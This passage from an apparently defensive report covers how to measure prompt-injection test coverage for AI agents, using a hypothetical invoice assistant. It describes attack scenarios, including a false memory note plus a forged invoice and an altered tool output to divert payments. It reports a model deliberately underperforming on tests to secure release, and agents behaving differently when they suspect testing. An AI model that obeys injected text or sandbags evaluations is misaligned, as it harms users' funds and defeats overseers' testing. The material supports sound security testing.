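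The survey's composite score does not measure resistance to attack either. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defence, it is

score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5).

If B is 5 and D is 10, raising A from 5 to 9 increases the score from about 6.1 to 6.4. So an agent that is easier to attack gets a better score, because the formula is meant to reward capability that comes with strong defences. The score may help a company decide how much capability to adopt, but it does not measure the chance of surviving an attack.

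Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) makes a more careful claim than the Tech Times headline. It says that nearly all the agents meet the three conditions for a hostile document to take them over: they read untrusted content, have access to private data and can send data out. The invoice assistant meets all three, as would almost any useful business agent. Meeting these conditions is a good reason to test an agent, but it does not predict the test result.

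### Why reported cases are a poor sample

Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, but IronCore Labs did. It tried to extract private information from an AI agent, starting with a published type of demonstration, and reported that its direct attacks by email failed. The public challenge with more than 6,000 emails, described earlier, also ended without a leak. Nobody can calculate a success rate from published cases without many more reports of failed attacks.

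Some reports give a partial denominator, such as the number of products tested. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven popular AI browsers and found four vulnerable. This is more informative than a report of one vulnerable browser, but it counts products rather than attempts, so the four could include both a browser that failed once in a thousand attempts and one that failed every time.

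Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. In Zhang and colleagues' scheduled checks with GPT-5.4, none of the agent's messages to the user revealed the attack. A victim might discover a wrong payment months later and blame an employee. For any one channel, the expected number of published incidents is roughly

attempts × P(success) × P(noticed, given success) × P(published, given noticed).

In this invented example, attackers send companies 10,000 hostile invoices in a year, and 100 succeed. Victims notice half of those successes and publish a tenth of the ones they notice, which gives five reports. Attackers also make 1,000 attempts to poison memories, and 500 succeed. Victims notice only 2% of those successes and again publish a tenth of the ones they notice, which gives one report. Counting reports would make invoices look like the bigger problem by five to one, although the memory attacks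 had five times as many successes.

Demonstrations add another distortion, because researchers choose which products to attack. Browser agents make striking demonstrations because they are popular and already have access to email and calendars. Their prominence in the cases from 2026 is therefore weak evidence that criminals prefer attacking them to, for example, poisoning training data, which is much harder to demonstrate on a commercial product.

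The invoice company can estimate how many attacks on its own assistant it misses. Suppose it sends 20 harmless test attacks through the usual channels without warning its staff, and they notice three, or 15%. If they also discover two real attacks in a year, a simple estimate of the true number is 2 / 0.15, or about 13. With only 20 tests, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 60. Real attackers may also hide better than the testers, so even 60 could be too low.

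## How much of the attack space a test can cover

The invoice company's staff will miss some real attacks, and its tests will leave out many possible ones. Even a few channels, tasks and harms combine into more scenarios than most companies can test.

### Counting the scenarios

Suppose the company limits its tests to five channels: user messages, retrieved documents, tool metadata, tool outputs and memory. Each is either compromised or honest, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 31 without the one in which every channel is honest. If the assistant has 20 ordinary tasks and the company is worried about 10 kinds of harm, the number of scenarios is

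31 × 20 × 10 = 6,200.

At 15 attempts each, 6,200 test cases require 93,000 runs. Adding system instructions, skills and training data would raise the number of combinations to 255 and the total to 765,000 runs.

Running many attacks may be affordable. *AutoPI* reports about 91,000 attempts on AgentDojo's tasks in 29 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on one graphics processor, but the target was a fairly small open model. The researchers did not attack the strongest commercial models because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four different attackers would have exceeded their budget.

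Human labour is harder to reduce, since someone has to build each task and write a check for each harm. The easiest way to reduce the work is to remove impossible scenarios. For example, a task that never searches the company's files can't expose the assistant to a poisoned document.

Under the earlier rule for finding the smallest compromise, a successful attack also reduces the testing left to do. If it uses a single channel, testers can skip 15 larger combinations for that task and harm. They can't skip any after a failed attack, because a better attack might succeed.

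### What pairwise testing gives up

A company that tests only the five single channels and ten pairs covers 15 combinations, which requires 3,000 scenarios and 45,000 runs. It does not test the 3,200 scenarios in which an attacker controls three or more channels.

Some thefts succeed only if the attacker compromises three channels. Suppose an attacker plants a false note in the assistant's memory that the paper supplier has changed banks, then sends an invoice with the new account number. The assistant looks up the supplier's record, finds the old account and stops. The payment goes through only if the attacker also alters the output of the tool that retrieves the record. If every pair of these channels fails, a test that compromises two channels at a time will not reveal the theft.

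Nobody knows how many real attacks cross from one application to another. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for web agents, reports 44 distinct attacks, three of which did. These attacks need longer chains of steps, which are harder to find, so the small number is weak evidence that they are rare.

The count also depends on how testers divide the channels. DTap's to-do list attack used an email, a Slack message and a calendar note. A pairwise test can include this attack if testers class all three as tool outputs, but not if they treat each service as its own channel, because the attack then needs three channels. Testers can partly avoid this problem by letting the attacker plant several texts in each compromised channel.

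In ordinary software testing, "pairwise" usually means choosing tests so that every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting, which takes far fewer tests. For the invoice assistant, 200 scenarios would be enough, one for each pair of task and harm, with the channels switched on and off in a suitable pattern. But each pair would be tested with only one combination of channels. If altered tool metadata could cause one particular harm in one particular task, the tests might never include all three at once.

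### Which scenarios to test first

A company that can afford only a few hundred scenarios has to rank them. One simple method, proposed here and not established practice, starts from the attacker's finances. A thief loses money on average unless the chance of success is above

break-even rate = cost of one attempt / gain from one success.

The table applies this to four of the earlier scenarios, with invented costs and gains.

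| Scenario | Cost of one attempt | Gain from one success | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order hidden in an invoice | €20 | €10,000 | 0.2% |
| False note and matching invoice | €50 | €10,000 | 0.5% |
| Altered tool description | €5,000 | €50,000 | 10% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | €20,000 | €100,000 | 20% |

The hidden instruction deserves the most test attempts, because an attacker profits from it even if it works only once in 500 tries. The estimate of the attacker's cost should include the risk of getting caught, which the company can only guess.

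This ranking works badly for attackers who don't want money, and for harms that cost the company far more than the attacker gains. A stolen customer list might sell for €500 and lead to a fine of €1 million. The company could make a second ranking based on its own losses and test the top of both lists.

Testers should also try each successful attack on other tasks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition with 1,433 winning attacks, many not specific to one kind of agent. For example, the same trick got a fake executive approval past an expense assistant and made a supply agent order 50 times too much.

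Because the rankings rest on guesses, testers should spend some of the budget on scenarios picked at random. Suppose they draw 60 of the 3,200 scenarios with three or more channels, and their attacks fail in all 60. They can then be 95% confident that the same attacks would work in less than 5% of the 3,200, but that could still be about 150 scenarios.

### What zero successes means

That calculation is an example of a general rule. If an attack has probability p of success in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

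p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

No attack beat Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards in the 129 browser scenarios, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the true rate of scenarios with a successful attack. If the rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks.

The invoice company can use its break-even rates to calculate how many trials it needs. It would need about 1,500 trials, with the attack failing in every one, to show that the hidden order works less than 0.2% of the time. The poisoned fine-tuning data has a break-even rate of 20%, so 14 such trials would be enough, though each would require training a model.

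The bound holds only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test, and a real attacker will look for one the testers never tried. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack succeeded in none of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in all of them. A bound calculated from the fixed attack's failures would have been correct for that attack but wouldn't have applied to the human attackers. Nor does the bound cover a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the trials.

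### Dependent trials and missed successes

Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. If every attempt were independent, the bound would fall to 0.23%. But successes can cluster in a few scenarios, as in Anthropic's computer-use test, so repeated attempts at one scenario add less information. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the effective number of trials as

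n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of scenarios, m is the number of attempts at each, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,290 attempts are worth about 235 and the bound is about 1.3%. A test with no successes provides no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count only the 129 scenarios. The 2.3% is then a limit on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

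The scenarios may also resemble each other. If testers had written 129 variations on 20 basic situations, and all variations on the same situation always had the same outcome, the bound would be 14%.

Test results can also depend on each other when the system retains memory from earlier tests. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends running each test from exactly the same state. In the public email challenge described earlier, the assistant began treating the emails as a possible security exercise, so the later failures were not independent of the earlier emails.

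Errors by the judge weaken the bound further. If the judge recognises only a share s of the successful attacks and misses the rest at random, the bound becomes 2.3% / s, which is 2.9% for a judge that catches 80% of them. But misses are often systematic. A program that checks only tool calls would miss every attack like EchoLeak, so a count of zero successes would give no bound on that kind of data theft.

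False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose attacks succeed in 0.5% of 1,000 runs, and a judge wrongly reports harm in 1% of the safe runs. The judge will report about ten false successes, while there will be only about five real ones. People can remove the false successes by reading every reported success, but they also need to read a random sample of the reported failures to check for successes the judge missed.

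### Many successes from few techniques

The number of scenarios and runs also doesn't show how varied the attacks were, because every attempt could use the same trick. To measure variety, testers need a list of techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text, whatever the goal or channel. Its six classes are injections that override an instruction, imitate a trusted source, disguise their text, give a reason to comply, invent a situation such as a role-play, or force a certain form of answer. The version used in *AutoPI*, by the same two researchers, divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

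Leaving out a technique can make a system look safer than it is. *AutoPI* cites Google results in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently did not exploit it fully.

The table compares four attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates are for roughly equal compute per attacker, but the technique counts come from runs in which the rival attackers had more.

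| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reward | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, with a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad search, but over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model only on those attacks might leave it vulnerable to attacks that don't claim authority.

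AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes attacks from the same list of techniques that the researchers count. They tried to limit this by labelling every attacker's texts with the same procedure, which ignored what the attacker had intended. In samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that did not use the list, PIMiner did as well or better over all the scenarios.

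These figures count techniques that worked, so a perfectly secure system would score zero. A company also needs to know which techniques its testers tried without success. *AutoPI* does not fully separate techniques that failed from techniques that were never tried, because its search stops at the first success in each scenario and may never reach the end of the list.

Real attacks also combine techniques, and the typical template in the researchers' data used three. The 34 techniques can form 5,984 different sets of three, but AutoPI instructs its attacker to use one sub-technique at a time. Damianakis and Psounis call the completeness of their six classes a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. The classes also cover only injected instructions, so they don't include the forged contract.

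*ASPIRE* (2026) defines coverage more broadly, as the number of distinct combinations of harm, technique and environment in which an attack succeeds. *AutoPI* reports that a version of ASPIRE that only refined earlier attacks succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% vs. 40.0%) but found fewer distinct weaknesses (24 vs. 81).

### PIPETTE and the larger set of attacks

Developers often train a model on a red team's successful attacks, so repetitive attacks may lead to a weaker defence. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested this with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

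PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each set of attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

The test used 40 hard tasks, chosen because simple attacks on the original model had already succeeded in them. The most successful of the three new attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 tasks, or 47.5%. For the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, the figure was 11 tasks, or 27.5%.

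With only 40 tasks, the 95% intervals are wide, about 33% to 63% for the PISmith copy and 16% to 43% for the other. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and the results were independent, a gap of at least eight tasks in either direction would occur about one time in ten.

The evidence could be stronger than this, because both copies faced the same tasks. If the 11 tasks were all among the 19, the copies would have differed in eight tasks, always to the disadvantage of the PISmith copy, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The larger set also gave the weaker defence in three of four setups, but if either set were equally likely to do so, the larger one would give the weaker defence in at least three of four about 31% of the time.

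They attribute this to both attackers reusing a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. PISmith and RL-Hammer each include a measure meant to encourage variety, but it compares wording, so a reworded copy can count as new. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reported that the attacker satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

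The experiment does not prove that repetition caused the weaker defence, because the two sets of attacks also differed in other ways. A more direct test would train on equal numbers of attacks and vary only the number of techniques. *AutoPI* cites a separate result that also suggests repetitive training attacks can weaken a defence. When researchers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

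The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team then built PIPETTE, which groups working attacks by technique instead of wording. It gives the attacker an extra reward for a working attack that uses a technique the attacker has not found before. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Agents trained by standard methods may stop work when they see suspicious text, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task undone.

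Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, or at most four tasks, on the three models tested. The interval for four successes in 40 is about 4% to 23%. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original, a difference of about three tasks if the test used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks.

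PIPETTE changed both the variety of the attacks and the way the agent learned from them, so these results do not show how much the variety contributed.

### Estimating the techniques nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme applies their methods to software tests. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new species is

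U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of species observed exactly once. The idea is that if many of the known species have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up yet.

Suppose the invoice company's testers collect 200 working attacks and sort them by their main technique. They find 20 techniques, six of which appear once and three twice. The chance that the next working attack will use a new technique is then about 6 / 200 = 3%. Another formula estimates the number of unseen techniques from f₁ and from f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

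f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 36 / 6 = 6.

This is best read as a minimum. Böhme also gives a formula for the benefit of further testing. In this example, 100 more working attacks should reveal about two new techniques, and the company can weigh that benefit against the cost of the extra testing.

The estimate describes only what the same search is likely to find next. If an attacker program repeats one trick 7,000 times, almost no techniques will appear exactly once, so U will be close to zero. That means this program is unlikely to find new techniques, but other attackers still might. For example, a program that writes only text would never discover that another browser extension could forge a click in Claude for Chrome.

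An adaptive attacker violates another assumption behind the estimates, because the chance of seeing each technique changes as the attacker learns. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested the estimates on AFL, a program that generates inputs to make software fail and adapts to the results. The errors shrank as the number of tests grew, over six programs and a total of 8.2 months of running time. This is encouraging, but AFL can run far more tests than is practical with an LLM agent.

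Labelling errors matter because the estimate depends on a few rare cases. If three of the six techniques that appeared once are really disguised copies of common ones, the estimate drops from 3% to 1.5%. The number of categories matters too, since sorting the attacks into 132 sub-techniques will usually leave more categories with a single example than sorting them into 34 techniques.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimates on artificial programs whose right answer is known. The invoice company could similarly plant, say, 30 weaknesses in a copy of the assistant and see how close the testers' estimate comes. It might also require more than a single example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing method to situations observed fewer than some chosen number of times, since one observation is little basis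 for trusting a system.

### Models that recognise a test

Even the scenarios a company tests may give the wrong result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found its highest rate of evaluation awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and deliberately did worse on some tests so that it could still be released. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which remarks about being tested became more common, even though the researchers had removed examples containing them early on.

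Counting the remarks in a model's reasoning that it is being tested is an imperfect measure, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* covers about 32,000 runs with six models. Wording that made a prompt look like a test was a better predictor of changes in refusal rates than remarks in the models' reasoning. The study measured refusals, not injections, and its results are correlations.

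An agent that suspects it is being tested could make an injection test understate or overstate the risk. It may look harder for hidden instructions or, as in the simulated workplaces, take risks with money it thinks is fake.

Suppose attacks succeed in 2% of runs, and the agent mentions a test in its reasoning in 40% of runs. If suspicion always stops the attack, all the successes come from the other 60%, where the success rate is 2% / 0.6 ≈ 3.3%. If suspicion has no effect, the rate in those runs is still 2%. If all the successes came from runs in which the agent mentioned a test, the rate in the other runs would be zero. The share of runs with such remarks therefore isn't enough to correct an injection result.

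Comparing runs in which the agent says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't helps a little, but a strange attack may both raise the agent's suspicion and fail because it is strange. A better experiment would run the same attacks in two replicas, one with obvious signs of a test, such as round sums and invented company names, and one with realistic records. If the success rates differ, the company should trust the result from the realistic replica more, though the agent may still recognise it as a replica.

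### A model coverage statement

A company can state these limits briefly next to its success rate. The example below is for the invoice assistant and uses invented results. The testers used the two rankings to choose 300 of the 3,000 scenarios with one or two compromised channels, and drew 60 at random from the 3,200 with three or more.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 4.2 with its model version, instructions, tool metadata and safeguards as of 20 November 2026. The results lapse if any of these changes. |
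| Channels | The testers compromised user messages, retrieved documents, tool metadata, tool outputs and memory. They did not test system instructions, skills or training data. |
| Attacker's powers | Outsiders knew which tools the assistant uses but not its instructions. They practised on a copy and saw only the replies a supplier would get. Dishonest employees saw every reply to their own messages. |
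| Budget | 360 scenarios with 15 attempts at each, or 5,400 runs. The attacker revised the text after each failure. |
| Successes | At least one attempt succeeded in 21 of the 300 ranked scenarios and in none of the 60 random ones. For the random group, the 95% upper bound is about 5% and applies only to attacks like those in the test. |
| Distinct techniques | The testers tried all 34 techniques in PIAtlas, and forged documents that contained no instructions. Twelve techniques produced 80 working attacks. Four of the twelve worked only once, so the chance that the same search's next success would use a new technique is about 5%. |
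| Untested combinations | 5,840 of the 6,200 scenarios, including 3,140 with three or more compromised channels. |
| Checks on the results | People read every reported success and 200 of the reported failures, and found two missed successes, which the figures above include. The agent's reasoning mentioned a test in 8% of runs, with an unknown effect on the success rate. |
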